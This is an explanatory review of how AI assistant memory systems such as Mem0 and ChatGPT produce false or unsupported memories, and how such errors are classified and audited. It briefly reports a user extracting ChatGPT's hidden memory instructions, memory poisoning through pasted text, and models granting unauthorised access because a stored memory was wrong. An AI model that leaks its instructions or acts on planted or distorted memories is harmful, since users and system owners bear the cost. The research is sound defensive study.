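# False and unsupported memories in AI assistants: how they arise and how they are measured

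## How an assistant turns conversations into stored memories

AI assistants such as ChatGPT store short written statements, called memories, for use in later conversations. A memory is usually about the user, for instance that they have two children or prefer brief replies. An assistant's memories about one person make up that person's user profile, which may be a list of separate entries or a single summary. A language model writes the memories from the conversation, often without the user asking. Some memories are false, and some go beyond what the user said.

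Assistants need stored memories because a language model carries nothing over from one conversation to the next. It works only from its context window, the limited stretch of text it can read at once. *Mem0* (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who mentions avoiding meat and dairy, then asks about dinner on another day, and the assistant suggests chicken.

An assistant could instead give the model every past conversation each time it answers. Chhikara and colleagues tested this on LoCoMo, a set of ten long conversations with questions about them. Given the full text, about 26,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per conversation, the model scored roughly 73%, as graded by a judge model (a language model that grades answers). With Mem0's stored memories it scored roughly 67%, but the memories took up under 1,800 tokens per question, and 95% of answers arrived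 within 1.4 seconds, compared with 17 seconds for the full text. The case for stored memories gets stronger as a history grows too long for any context window.

### An invented conversation

In this invented example, a user does not live in Leeds, has no allergies and eats meat. She tells her assistant that she is thinking of applying for a job in Leeds and that her sister Ana has a nut allergy. The assistant mentions in passing that the user is vegetarian, which she has never said, and she does not respond to the remark. In a later session, she says she has dropped the Leeds plan.

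| What happens | Correct memory | False memory |
|---|---|---|
| The user is thinking of applying for a job in Leeds | "Is thinking of applying for a job in Leeds" | "Lives in Leeds" |
| The user says her sister Ana has a nut allergy | "Has a sister, Ana, who has a nut allergy" | "Has a nut allergy" |
| The assistant remarks that the user is vegetarian; she does not respond | None | "Is vegetarian" |
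| In a later session the user drops the Leeds plan | "Has dropped the plan to apply for a job in Leeds" | None new, but the first correct memory is now out of date |

### The steps in Mem0's 2025 design

Mem0 is an open-source memory system that developers build into their own assistants, and its 2025 design is public in unusual detail. In the first step, extraction, a language model reads a conversation and proposes new memories. Mem0 runs this step whenever a new pair of messages arrives, typically a user message and the assistant's reply. The model receives the new pair, the ten messages before it, and a summary of the whole conversation so far. A separate process writes the summary and updates it from time to time, so the model receives anything older than those ten messages only in paraphrase. It is supposed to take facts only from the new pair and use the rest as context. From the first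 session above, it should propose two candidates, the job idea and Ana's allergy.

Comparison with existing memories comes next. The software converts each candidate into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning near one another, and fetches the ten stored memories closest to it. Then comes the update, the step in which existing memories are open to change, merging or deletion. A second call to the language model receives the candidate together with those ten memories and chooses one of four operations:

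- ADD stores the candidate as a new memory, because nothing equivalent exists.
- UPDATE replaces a related memory with a fuller version. In the published algorithm the replacement goes ahead only if the new text contains more information than the old.
- DELETE removes a memory that the candidate contradicts.
- NOOP ("no operation") leaves everything as it was.

The documentation page for Mem0's *custom update memory prompt* includes worked examples. In one, "User likes to play cricket" becomes "Loves to play cricket with friends". In another, a stored "I really like cheese pizza" and a new "Loves chicken pizza" merge into "Loves cheese and chicken pizza", which changes "really like" to "loves" for cheese pizza. Such a change matters little for pizza but more if the memory concerns a medical condition or an intention to move house.

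The inputs to the second call matter more than the wording of its prompt. The call receives the candidate memories and the stored memories, but not the conversation. If extraction has wrongly turned a remark about applying for a job into "Lives in Leeds", the model can't check the memory against the remark. If the profile already contains the user's real home town, a model that follows its instructions correctly will replace the true memory with the false one.

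Deletion also loses information. In the documentation's example, the new fact "Dislikes cheese pizza" removes "Loves cheese pizza", but the dislike isn't stored. The pseudocode that Chhikara and colleagues published works the same way. When the user drops the Leeds plan, a DELETE would clear the outdated memory and leave no record that she had considered the job.

The assistant then stores the memories that remain. Mem0, for example, uses a database that holds each memory's text and its embedding. *Mem0* (zby, 2026), a review of the project's code as it stood in May 2026, found timestamps and a history of operations for each memory, but no record of the exact passage behind it or the version of the extraction prompt that produced it. Anyone who wants to check such memories against their source later therefore has to keep the conversations separately.

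When an assistant answers a question, a retrieval step selects stored memories and adds them to the model's input. In the 2025 tests, the model was given the question and the retrieved memories, and was told to answer from the memories alone and to prefer the most recent when two conflicted. It could not look up what the user had originally said. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026), an audit of how assistants write memories, warns that an assistant may later treat a stored memory as established fact and combine it with others to reach new conclusions. For example, if the invented user asks for a nearby dentist, the memory "Lives in Leeds" can lead the assistant to recommend one in the wrong city.

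### What Mem0 changed in April 2026

Mem0 has since given up automatic updating. In *Introducing The Token-Efficient Memory Algorithm* (2026), the company explains that the second call was slow and that it destroyed information, sometimes by overwriting key parts of the original fact and sometimes by deleting things that mattered later. The new algorithm makes a single call to the language model, which can only add memories.

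Mem0's *Open Source* migration guide lists the steps. The software fetches the ten most closely related memories and gives them to the model so that it can avoid repeating them. The model then extracts all the distinct new facts in a single pass. The software computes embeddings, discards exact duplicates, inserts the rest, and links memories that mention the same person, place or thing. The duplicate check compares hashes, which are short codes computed from the text, so it catches only identical wording. If the model extracts both "Lives in Leeds" and "Is based in Leeds", the software stores both.

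The profile therefore keeps "Is thinking of applying for a job in Leeds" beside the newer memory that she has given up the idea, and retrieval has to rank the newer one first. Mem0 acknowledges on its evaluation page that questions about changed facts are the hardest kind for this design, since an older fact can still surface next to a newer one. The company has added a further pass that reads each new memory alongside the source conversation and labels its type, such as a plan or a state, and its timing. These labels slightly adjust the ranking of memories at retrieval but never exclude one. As Mem0 describes it, the pass records when things happened but does not reject a memory that the conversation doesn't support.

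A false memory also lasts longer under the new design because a later correction from the user doesn't automatically overwrite it, although developers can still edit or delete it with an explicit command. According to Mem0's platform guide, the new algorithm does not reprocess stored memories, so an older profile can mix memories from both designs. If a tester finds an error in such a profile, the memory's date can help show whether the current extraction prompt was responsible.

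The other big change is that the new algorithm stores the assistant's own statements, which the old one often ignored. In its announcement, Mem0 says these statements are stored "with equal weight" and gives the example of an assistant reporting that it has booked a flight for March 3. The assistant is the right source for that fact because it made the booking, but it is not a source for whether the user eats meat. Treating "you're vegetarian" as equal to the user's own statements, just because the assistant said it, can lead to the third false memory in the table. According to zby, the extraction prompt includes an instruction to record each memory's attribution, which could help a developer separate the two cases.

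Mem0 reports that the new algorithm raised the score for recalling what the assistant had said from 46.4 to 98.2 on LongMemEval, a benchmark of questions about long chat histories. This is a real improvement in recall, but an assistant can raise such a score by storing more of its own remarks. The score also measures only answers to the benchmark's questions, so a false memory that affects none of those answers doesn't lower it. Unless it states otherwise, Mem0 reports scores with the model given the 200 highest-ranked memories, whereas its open-source library returns 20 by default.

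### Saved memories and the synthesised summary in ChatGPT

ChatGPT has had two forms of memory, which need different tests. The older form, saved memories, is a list of separate entries. Willison (2024), in *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*, prompted the assistant to print the feature's hidden instructions, which describe a tool named "bio". The model sends the tool a message containing the information to keep, and that text appears in later conversations under the heading "model set context". The model can also use the tool to change or delete entries. It does all this during the conversation, whereas Mem0 extracts memories in a separate step.

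According to *Dreaming*, OpenAI's account of how the feature developed, saved memories launched in April 2024 and relied on strong cues, such as an instruction to remember a trip to Singapore. However, in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined 2,050 entries written through the bio tool, from ChatGPT users who had donated their histories, and found that only 84 followed a message with an explicit request. They identified requests by searching for words such as "remember", "store" and "forget", so they would have missed subtler ones, but these are unlikely to account for most of the other 1,966 entries.

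The newer form began in April 2025, when OpenAI introduced a background process that it calls dreaming. It synthesises memory from many past chats without the user having to ask. At first it supplemented the saved entries. *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported on 4 June 2026 that a much more capable version had begun to roll out that day. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* describes the result as a broad summary that ChatGPT continually updates. Some users can still switch back to the old list.

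A saved entry is one sentence, and a tester can compare it with the chat it came from. The summary is harder to audit. The page that users see is a high-level view that may omit details ChatGPT can use, so a tester can't conclude that "Is vegetarian" is missing from memory just because the page doesn't show it. Depending on the user's plan and region, the summary can also draw on files and connected email, so a statement with no basis in any chat may still be supported by a file or an email.

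OpenAI designed the new version partly to deal with memories that go out of date. In its example, "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026" after the trip ends. This keeps the assistant from recommending takeaway food in Singapore after the user has left. But the end of July doesn't prove that the user went. If the user cancelled the trip and never mentioned it, the update replaces an outdated plan with a false event. Similarly, a memory that someone was thinking of applying for a job in Leeds could become a memory that they applied.

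OpenAI evaluates memory by checking whether ChatGPT's answers carry useful context forward, follow preferences and stay current. Whether the conversation supports each memory behind an answer is a separate question that needs its own terms.

### Supported memories, unsupported memories and omissions

A memory is supported if everything in it follows from what the user and the assistant had said by the time the assistant wrote it. A memory is unsupported if any part of it does not follow from that conversation, even if that part is true. An omission is a fact that the assistant should have stored or updated but did not.

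The word "whole" matters in the first definition because a memory can be unsupported even when its individual facts come from the conversation. *Memory Is a Derivation* applies the same standard, requiring the conversation to support a memory's full meaning. In "Has a nut allergy", the user and the allergy both come up in the conversation, but the memory attaches the allergy to the wrong sister. "Lives in Leeds" likewise takes a real place and changes the user's relation to it. *MemGuard* (2026), a study of contaminated memories, has a starker case, in which "I've been stressed at work lately" becomes "User has anxiety disorder".

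No assistant should store everything, so only some omissions should count as errors. *TRUSTMEM* (2026), a study of how to train models to write reliable memories, offers a workable limit. It instructs its judge model to ignore missing nonessential details and count only gaps that would probably make a future answer wrong. Leaving out Ana's allergy would clearly count if the user ever asked for help with a family dinner. Leaving out the change of plan would also count. The memory "Is thinking of applying for a job in Leeds" was supported on the day the assistant wrote it, but if it stands alone after the later session, the error is an omission at update.

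These definitions concern faithfulness, which is how well the conversation supports a memory, rather than whether the memory is true. If the user had been joking or lying about Leeds, a memory that recorded her words accurately would be supported but false. A memory can also be true with little or no support. Dash and colleagues describe a participant who asked for bands like Nirvana, after which ChatGPT stored "User likes Nirvana". That memory is probably true but weakly supported, because people also ask such things on behalf of a friend or for a party playlist. And if the invented user turned out to be vegetarian after all, "Is vegetarian" would be true only by chance. Most tests can measure only faithfulness, because testers usually have the conversation but no access to the user's life.

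Developers do not always want memories to stay this close to the record. In its announcement, Mem0 gives the example of a user who orders from the same Thai restaurant every Friday for two months, and argues that a good system should have worked out that this person loves Thai food. The orders certainly support "Often orders Thai food on Fridays". "Loves Thai food" goes further. It is useful and quite likely right, but careful people could disagree about whether the orders establish it.

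## The kinds of false memory and what produces each

The three false memories in the Leeds conversation went wrong in different ways and need different fixes, so a count of false memories is much more useful to a developer if it separates the kinds.

The table gives a working classification. Its examples come from the invented conversation, from the error taxonomy in the appendix to *MemGuard* (the senior PM, the anxiety disorder and the move from Berlin) and from *Memory Is a Derivation* (the move to Boston).

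| Kind | Definition | Example | Step that usually causes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Nothing in the conversation could have prompted the memory | The user never mentions a job; the memory reads "User is a senior PM at Google" | Extraction |
| Inference stored as fact | The memory states as fact something that the user's words only hint at | "I've been stressed at work lately" becomes "User has anxiety disorder" | Extraction |
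| Assistant's remark stored as the user's | The only source for a fact about the user is the assistant | "Is vegetarian" | Extraction |
| Wrong person | The fact is right but belongs to someone else | "Has a nut allergy" | Extraction |
| Plan or passing state stored as settled | The memory drops a doubt, a condition or a limit in time | "Lives in Leeds" | Extraction, or rewriting at update |
| Unstated relation | Each fact is right, but nobody stated the link between them | The user mentions a move to Boston and a new job; the memory says she moved because of the job | Extraction, or merging at update |
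| Outdated memory | The memory was right once and stayed in place after the facts changed | "User lives in Berlin", after the user has reported moving to Amsterdam | Update |

A single false memory can belong to several kinds. *FACTWASH* (2026), a study of AI rewriting that turns hearsay into fact, gave Mem0 the sentence "Rumor has it Alice now has admin access after the reorg". Mem0 stored that Alice "was promoted to admin around late July or early August 2026". It turned the rumour into a fact and the access into a promotion, and added a date that isn't in the source. The example comes from a single run on 15 short texts, so it shows that such errors happen but is little evidence of how often.

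Some errors fit none of the seven kinds. In another of MemGuard's examples, a user says they are allergic to shellfish, "not just sensitive", and carry an EpiPen, but the memory reads "User is mildly sensitive to shellfish". The memory contradicts the user, so a tester needs a further category for plain distortion. The classification also leaves out false content that an attacker plants deliberately, for instance in text that a user pastes into a chat. *FORGETMENOT* (2026) tests this route into memory.

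### Three examples from HaluMem

*HaluMem* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that tests each step of a memory system separately, includes examples of false memories that are very close to the correct ones.

In the first case, the assistant says it remembers that the user's friends Linda and Mark supported them. The user replies, "Thank you! My friends Linda and Joseph...", and the system stores the name Mark. As with "Is vegetarian", the system has stored the assistant's remark as the user's, but this error is harder to catch because the user did respond. An extraction model that treats "Thank you!" as agreement will keep the wrong name, even though the user gives the right one a few words later.

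In the second, a user says that a recent fascination with parrots has made them reconsider their earlier dislike. The system stores "Dislikes parrots". The user did mention the dislike, but the memory omits only that it is over. A check that looked for the words "dislike" and "parrots" in the conversation would pass this memory.

In the third example, the system fails to update a memory. The assistant recalls that the user's health has improved to "Good", the user corrects this to "Poor", and the system keeps "Good". The outdated memory and the assistant's remark agree, and only the user's correction contradicts them.

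### MemGuard's five write errors

MemGuard sorts errors made while writing memories into five types:

- *Memory missing*: the conversation contained the information, but the system never stored it.
- *Abstraction error*: the system stored the information in a distorted or incomplete form, as with the shellfish allergy.
- *Update error*: new information should have replaced an old memory and did not.
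- *Hallucinated memory write*: the memory has no basis in the conversation.
- *Spurious inference stored*: the memory goes well beyond a loosely related statement.

Spurious inference and pure invention are easy to confuse, so MemGuard instructs its judge model to label a memory a spurious inference if any statement in the conversation, however distant, could have led to it. This keeps the pure invention category small but makes the spurious inference category very broad. "Lives in Leeds", "Has a nut allergy" and "Is vegetarian" could all receive the same label, although they have different causes.

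The label can also depend on the question that exposed the error. MemGuard starts from wrong answers and first checks whether the conversation contained a correct answer. Suppose the assistant has stored "Has a nut allergy" and nothing about Ana. If a tester asks who in the family has a nut allergy, the conversation contains the answer, so the judge should report an abstraction error. If the tester asks what the user is allergic to, the conversation contains no answer, so the same memory counts as a spurious inference. MemGuard's judge labelled a sample of 300 wrong answers, and people who checked its detailed labels agreed with 93% of them. The scheme therefore works well for explaining wrong answers. It is less suited to checking a user profile entry by entry, where no question has been asked and most false memories may not yet have done any harm.

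### Lost qualifiers

Compression has the best experimental support of the causes researchers have proposed. Extraction compresses a stretch of conversation into a short sentence that has to make sense on its own. Words such as "probably", "only if" and "for now" are easy to drop, because the sentence still reads well without them.

Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, tested this by giving the same kind of hedged remark to three memory stores. Two of them, Mem0 and LangMem, use a language model to rewrite conversations as facts. The third kept each message word for word. A typical remark was that a user had mentioned Alice's promotion. In all ten trials, Mem0 and LangMem turned the remark into a confident statement that Alice was an administrator, and the word-for-word store never did. The trials were few and artificial, but the direct comparison suggests that the rewriting was the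 cause.

Memory systems lose conditions in the same way. *MemFail* (Garg, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses short essays about invented people, each with a conditional rule. One character, Thorne, builds clockwork automatons only when his motivation is at least 8 out of 10. One system stored that he builds automatons and keeps a motivation chart, but not the threshold. When asked whether he would start building at 5 out of 10, the model replied that he probably would not begin a full build but might tinker.

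Garg and colleagues also ran a baseline that stored every conversation unaltered, so it couldn't lose a condition. It did best on these conditional rules and worst on questions that required several scattered facts, because unaltered conversations are harder to search. Replacing the language model inside the memory systems with a stronger one helped little and sometimes made the answers worse. Weak models are therefore probably not the only reason conditions get lost, although this test measured answers and did not count false memories directly.

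According to *Rethinking How to Remember* (2026), an extraction model that reads a longer stretch of dialogue at once either drops minor facts or merges several into one bloated entry, even when its prompt forbids merging. Merging can also introduce a relation that the conversation never stated. The memory "The user moved to Boston because of the new job" is supported only if the conversation establishes the move, the job and the causal link, and a model that puts the two facts in one sentence can easily add the link itself. *Memory Is a Derivation* found one such case, involving a plan to found a sports academy, but reports that its natural data contained few memories with explicit relations. Nobody yet knows how common this kind of false memory is in practice.

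### The LAPSE experiment

The most carefully controlled evidence on lost qualifiers concerns verb form. "I am working at Corvida" suggests a job that may be temporary, while "I work at Corvida" presents it as settled. In *Memory Consolidation Flattens the Temporal Shape of User Facts*, Panthi, Yeamin and colleagues (2026) tested whether this difference survives when a model writes a memory. They used LAPSE, their benchmark of matched statements that differ only in verb form.

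In the main test, a user gives a quick life update containing one of the two forms, asks for podcast recommendations, and then asks the model to write concise notes about the user for future sessions. The statements cover eight kinds of fact, including jobs, lodgings, vehicles and evening classes, with 16 pairs of each. Fixed rules then classify each note. A note counts as flattened if "I am working" has become "works". The rules also detect the opposite change, from "I work" to "is working".

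Panthi and colleagues chose three models for the main test before collecting data. In 210 of 381 usable pairs, the model flattened the "I am working" statement and left the other statement in the pair unchanged, while the reverse never happened.

| Model | Usable pairs | Only the "I am working" form changed | Only the "I work" form changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 128 | 87 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 128 | 71 | 0 |
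| GLM-5.2 | 125 | 52 | 0 |

Across all 11 models, the count was 722 of 1,397 pairs, again with no reversals. Two of the researchers labelled 64 of the notes without knowing which model or condition they came from. One agreed with the automatic labels on 60 notes and the other on 58.

The direction of the error is much better established than its frequency, which varied widely by model and topic. DeepSeek V4 Flash flattened all 16 statements about lodgings and GPT-5.6 Luna flattened none of them, while all three models often flattened statements about jobs and vehicles. The rate was also lower on real text. Panthi and colleagues collected 104 statements from existing sets of conversations. Among those in the simple "I am working" form with no other time cue, each model flattened between 5 and 9 of the 27 to 29 it received.

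Three released memory systems made the same change when their own extraction steps ran on DeepSeek V4 Flash. Mem0 flattened 49 of 128 statements, Graphiti 47 of the 95 it stored, and Letta 62 of 90. With Gemini 3 Flash, Mem0 flattened only 15 of 128, so a result for a memory system holds only for the model it was running. In two further tests of 128 notes each, Mem0 with DeepSeek also removed explicit phrases, dropping "for now" from 91 notes and "at the moment" from 104. Most of these notes kept only a date, from which a later model can work out how old a fact is but not that the user described it as temporary.

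Someone who "is working" at Corvida also "works" there, so most judges would pass the flattened note on the day the assistant wrote it. Panthi and colleagues tested separately whether the lost cue matters months later. They gave a model one dated note, a request from the user and two tools. One tool completed the request using the stored fact, and the other first asked the user to confirm it. With eight-month-old notes, GLM-5.2 acted without asking on 64% of the "works" notes and 40% of the "is working" notes.

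Other models behaved differently:

- Gemini 3 Flash, with notes one month old, showed the same pattern with a smaller gap, 46% against 39%.
- Kimi K2.6, which the researchers added later, did the reverse and acted more often on "is working".
- GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 asked about every note a month or more old, and Gemma 4 31B never asked.

The test counts how often a model acted without asking, but it doesn't measure how often the action would have been wrong. It does show that one verb can change what some assistants do, so a memory that looks harmless when written can later lead an assistant to skip a useful question.

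Telling the extraction model to preserve tense eliminated flattening in GPT-5.6 Luna and Qwen3-8B, but OLMo-2-32B went from flattening 59% of the statements to flattening all of them. Storing the user's own words alongside the memory worked better. In an exploratory test with 120 facts, DeepSeek V4 Flash flattened 99 when it wrote free text. Given those free-text memories, GLM-5.2 treated the two forms almost alike, acting only on the "works" note in 23 pairs and only on the "is working" note in 19. When the record included the user's words, those counts were 113 and 18.

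LAPSE measures the loss but doesn't establish its cause. Memory notes are usually in the third person and the simple present, and a model that rewrote everything in that style would produce this one-way pattern. A model might also record a temporary job as a lasting one because most jobs last. Panthi and colleagues say their design can't separate these explanations.

### Causes with weaker evidence

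Some extraction prompts may encourage a model to produce a memory even from small talk. *AnchorMem* (2026) prompts the model for what each speaker "would plausibly remember" and instructs it not to omit anything they are likely to remember, although it also warns against generalising. By contrast, *AtomMem* (2026) instructs the model to avoid speculation and to return an empty list if a message contains nothing valuable.

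That is a plausible source of inventions and weak inferences, but so far it is only a proposal. Chen and colleagues make a related suggestion, that two of the systems they tested stored so many of the assistant's false remarks because they extract too much in general. But they compared whole products, which differ in many other ways. A proper test would run the same conversations through one model with two prompts, one of which explicitly allows an empty answer, and count the false memories from each. Better wording may not help every model, since LAPSE's instruction about tense had mixed results.

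A second proposed cause is the loss of speaker labels. *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation* (2026) argues that storing memories as plain text obscures where each came from and how much authority it has. For example, the profile entry "Is vegetarian" doesn't show that the assistant said it first. The paper's proposed system keeps this information and did better than others on two memory benchmarks, but those results don't show that labels prevent false memories at extraction.

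More direct evidence comes from retrieval. *Stale, Misattributed, or Late* (2026) put facts from ten conversations into one store and asked about speakers who shared a name with someone in another conversation. In 54% of cases, the facts given to the model included one from a different speaker's conversation. Filtering by the speaker's conversation partner reduced this to 30%. Each stored fact may have been correct in its own conversation, so this result shows how missing labels harm retrieval but leaves open what effect they have when memories are written.

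Speaker labels would not prevent every error about people, either. In the Leeds conversation, the user was talking about her sister Ana's allergy, so the label "said by the user" would be accurate but would not stop the system from storing "Has a nut allergy" as a fact about the user. *SocialMemBench* (2026), a benchmark for group conversations, has the extraction model name the person each fact is about, separately from the person who said it. A memory system needs to record the speaker to catch the assistant's remarks, and the subject to avoid attributing Ana's allergy to the user.

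MemGuard proposes that false memories also arise when a system mixes one-off events with stable facts. In its example, a friend of the user took ibuprofen for a headache and felt better. A system that stores both kinds of information together may turn this into "Ibuprofen is effective for headaches". MemGuard therefore keeps facts, events and rules of behaviour in separate stores, and never lets an entry in one overwrite an entry in another.

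The evidence that separation helps is indirect. On PerLTQA, a benchmark of questions about personal histories, MemGuard answered 76.3% of questions correctly with a single shared store and 69.7% when the only change was to separate the stores. Accuracy rose to 79.4% when it also chose which stores to search and followed links between them. These percentages measure correct answers, so they can't show whether separate stores contained fewer false memories. On HaluMem, the full MemGuard system wrote more accurate memories than the systems it was compared with, but it also splits conversations into single facts and makes a second pass for missed information, and any of these changes could be responsible.

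### Whether an omission is a hallucination

Researchers disagree about whether a missing memory belongs in this classification. Chen and colleagues define memory hallucination to include omissions as well as fabrications, errors and conflicts, so by their definition an assistant that never records Ana's allergy has hallucinated.

This view has some merit. A guest with a nut allergy is in danger whether the assistant has recorded the allergy wrongly or not at all. A gap can also make true memories misleading. In the ibuprofen example, the missing fact is that the drug can trigger symptoms in people with asthma. An assistant that remembers only the friend's recovery could give dangerous advice to a user with asthma, even though everything it stored is true.

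The broad definition has practical problems. A missing memory contains no claim to compare with the conversation. The two errors also tend to trade off. An assistant that stores nothing has no false memories but omits everything, while one that stores every passing remark omits little but probably has many false memories. A single hallucination rate could give both the same score. HaluMem's own metrics avoid this by counting hallucinations and omissions separately for both updates and answers. MemGuard is inconsistent in a similar way. Its table of contamination errors includes missing memories, but its instructions to the judge describe a missing memory as an omission, "not contamination of existing content". Counting the two errors separately is better, whatever a tester calls the total.

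A tester should count a memory as false if it leaves out a condition, as with Thorne's automatons, because the remaining statement is too broad. An outdated memory such as "User lives in Berlin" is an omission at update, and a tester who also counts it as an extraction error will count one mistake twice.

A memory can become false without any mistake by the memory system. Kwon built sessions in which Alice was an administrator at first and later lost that role. When the session mentioned the change, both Mem0 and LangMem corrected the memory. When the change happened outside the session, both kept the old statement in all four trials. No memory system could have detected the change from the conversation alone, but it could have marked the statement as old or uncertain, which would have given a later model a reason to check.

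### Inferences that carry a label

The other boundary case is an inference that is labeled as an inference. In Mem0's Thai restaurant example, "Loves Thai food" is open to dispute, but "Probably loves Thai food, judging by weekly orders" is not an error. It states only a likelihood, which the orders support, so it meets the definition of a supported memory.

An inference can be unsupported even when it is labelled as an inference. "Probably has an anxiety disorder" is unsupported if the only evidence is one remark about stress at work, because most people who mention such stress have no disorder. The tester has to judge whether the conversation makes the claim as likely as stated in the memory. That judgement will often be close, so it makes sense to report labelled inferences separately from plain statements of fact.

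The label also has to affect what the model does. Kwon tested this with an assistant that controls access to a system. One user, Alice, was only allowed to view things, but the assistant's memory listed her as an administrator. When the memory was worded as fact, all five models wrongly granted 81% of her requests. When "probably" was added, two Claude models granted none, Llama 3.1 70B granted 24%, and GPT-4o mini and Qwen 2.5 72B granted 40%. Most models treated "reportedly" like a plain assertion. A separate tag marking the memory as unverified was also unreliable, and in one access test it made no difference to two of the five models. The requests were artificial and few, so the exact percentages matter less than the differences between hedges.

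*Agent Zero Memory* (2026) stores inferences separately from facts that it ties to a source. A system that keeps everything as plain sentences has to rely on qualifiers such as "probably" to mark the difference, and *Memory Is a Derivation* found that repeated rewriting often removes them. If "Probably loves Thai food" becomes "Loves Thai food" without new information from the user, the original inference was acceptable and the update introduced the error.

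## Deciding whether a stored memory is supported

Two careful testers can disagree about whether the same memory is an error. One may have read only the message that triggered it while the other read the whole conversation, or one may have accepted a memory that was mostly right. Testers can avoid such disagreements by agreeing on a procedure in advance. The steps below follow DerivAudit, the audit method in *Memory Is a Derivation*:

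1. Fix the cut-off. Only what the user and the assistant had said before the system wrote the memory counts as evidence.
2. Choose how much of that history the judge sees, and record the choice. The judge can be a person or a judge model.
3. Split the memory into everything that must hold for the whole to be true, including timing, doubts and links between facts.
4. Label each part supported, contradicted or undecided.
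5. Accept the memory only if every part is supported.

### Two worked examples

The table applies the procedure to "The user moved to Boston because of the new job", using three invented conversations.

| Part | "My new job is in Boston, so we moved here in March." | "We moved to Boston in March." Weeks later: "I love my new job." | "We moved to Boston to be near my mother. I found a new job afterwards." |
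|---|---|---|---|
| The user moved to Boston | Supported | Supported | Supported |
| The user has a new job | Supported | Supported | Supported |
| The job was the reason | Supported | Undecided | Contradicted |
| Whole memory | Supported | Unsupported | Unsupported |

The second conversation is the hard one to judge because the memory is plausible and may well be true, but the user never gave a reason for the move.

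In one HaluMem conversation, Sharon Brown, one of the benchmark's invented users, hoped to establish a sports academy, and her social network was described as supportive. From this, a model recorded that she was actively building the academy and that her network supported that effort. The conversation supports the claim that her network is supportive, but leaves two others undecided: that she had started building the academy, and that her network supported that work. Hoping to found an academy doesn't establish that she had started, and friends who are supportive in general may have had nothing to do with it. DerivAudit's wider search of the earlier conversation found no evidence to settle either claim.

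"Undecided" covers two situations that DerivAudit keeps apart: the conversation may contain too little evidence, or the part may be too vague for anyone to judge. DerivAudit's annotators, which are language models, never choose a label directly. They answer three questions about each part:

- Does it have a definite meaning?
- Does any set of passages establish it?
- Does any set of passages establish the opposite?

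A fixed rule then turns the answers into a label. When the researchers reworded the instructions, the answers were more stable (0.81 to 0.91) than labels annotators chose directly (0.69 to 0.78).

Contradictions are rare. In one batch of 160 memories, each split into about four parts, only 4 of 631 final labels were "contradicted". Checking only for conflicts with the conversation would therefore miss most unsupported memories.

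Two statements do not contradict each other if the facts changed between them, such as when a user moves from Boston to Denver, because they describe different times.

Some scoring schemes give credit for a partly correct memory. HaluMem (Chen et al.) uses a judge model that splits a memory into points of information and gives it 2 if the sources support all of them, 1 if they support only some, and 0 if they support none. The Boston memory would get 1 for the second conversation. Partial credit is useful for comparing systems, but an assistant that retrieves this memory will use the whole sentence, including the invented reason. The all-or-nothing rule is therefore better for deciding whether one memory is safe to rely on.

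### What the judge gets to see

The amount of conversation a judge sees can change the result considerably. Dash and colleagues had GPT-4o rate how well the conversation supported each ChatGPT memory in their study, from 1 (unsupported or contradicted) to 5 (directly stated). The average was 3.4 when the judge saw only the message that triggered the memory, 4.11 when it also saw the user's earlier messages in the same conversation, and 4.25 when it saw the fullest history.

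That last figure should be read with caution because the fullest history included memories that ChatGPT had already stored. If "Lives in Leeds" counts as evidence, it can support "Commutes within Leeds", even if the user said neither. DerivAudit therefore doesn't accept earlier memories as independent evidence. Judges can also lack relevant evidence however long the history is. Dash and colleagues found that some low-rated memories might have come from uploaded files the judge never saw.

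The tester also has to decide whose statements can support a memory. HaluMem's instructions let the judge accept anything stated in the dialogue or the reference memories, and they don't exclude an assistant's unconfirmed remarks about the user. A judge could therefore accept "Is vegetarian" because the assistant had said it. HaluMem counts such cases with a separate measure, but a tester who borrows only the accuracy prompt should add a rule that the assistant's statements alone can't establish facts about the user.

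### How much a wider search changes the verdict

*Memory Is a Derivation* measured how seeing more of the conversation affects annotators' judgments of 400 unedited memories. Half were written from LoCoMo conversations and half from HaluMem-Medium, the shorter version of the HaluMem benchmark. Two memory-writing pipelines produced the memories, each with citations to the passages it was supposedly based on. Annotators judged every memory twice, first with only the cited passages and then with up to 12 more from the conversation before the cut-off, for a maximum of 16 in total. The extra passages were chosen by BM25, a keyword search method. Annotators saw the passages in chronological order, with no sign of which ones the writer had cited.

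Two model instances labelled each memory independently, and a third settled disagreements without being told which instance had given which answer. Human reviewers agreed with a sample of the labels 96.0% of the time.

| Result | LoCoMo | HaluMem-Medium |
|---|---|---|
| Supported by the citations alone | 53.5% | 47.0% |
| Citations insufficient | 42.5% | 51.0% |
| Share of those that wider history rescued | 60.0% | 59.8% |
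| Supported with wider history | 79.5% | 77.0% |

After the wider search, 17–21% of all the memories remained unsupported. An audit that checked only the citations would have reported more than twice that rate, mostly because the writer had cited too little. The true rate may be somewhat lower than 17–21%, since a keyword search can miss a supporting passage that uses different words. DerivAudit counts a memory as unresolved if its search hit the cap without finding support, and it left 9 of the 400 memories without a firm label.

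Seeing more of the conversation can also expose an error. In one LoCoMo conversation, Tim says he is learning the violin, and he answers "about four months" to a question about the piano. The stored memory is that he has been learning the violin for about four months. The annotators accepted it when they saw only the citations but rejected it when they saw more of the conversation.

Citations are therefore useful starting points for finding evidence, but checking them alone is not enough. *From Relevant Memories to Sufficient Evidence* (2026), a study of how assistants use stored memories, found that citations in the system it tested often reproduced the text of a summary instead of the original dialogue, so even an exact quotation could repeat an earlier mistake. Mem0 keeps no citations, so a tester has to search the whole saved conversation for evidence.

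The judge should check each memory against the relevant passages together. Among the memories that the citations supported, 25 of 107 from LoCoMo and 14 of 94 from HaluMem-Medium needed two or more passages to support them. A judge that checked one passage at a time would reject these memories.

### Why scattered evidence misleads a judge

Showing a judge several passages at once creates a different problem, because the passages may establish each fact in a memory but not the link between those facts, and the judge can easily assume that link.

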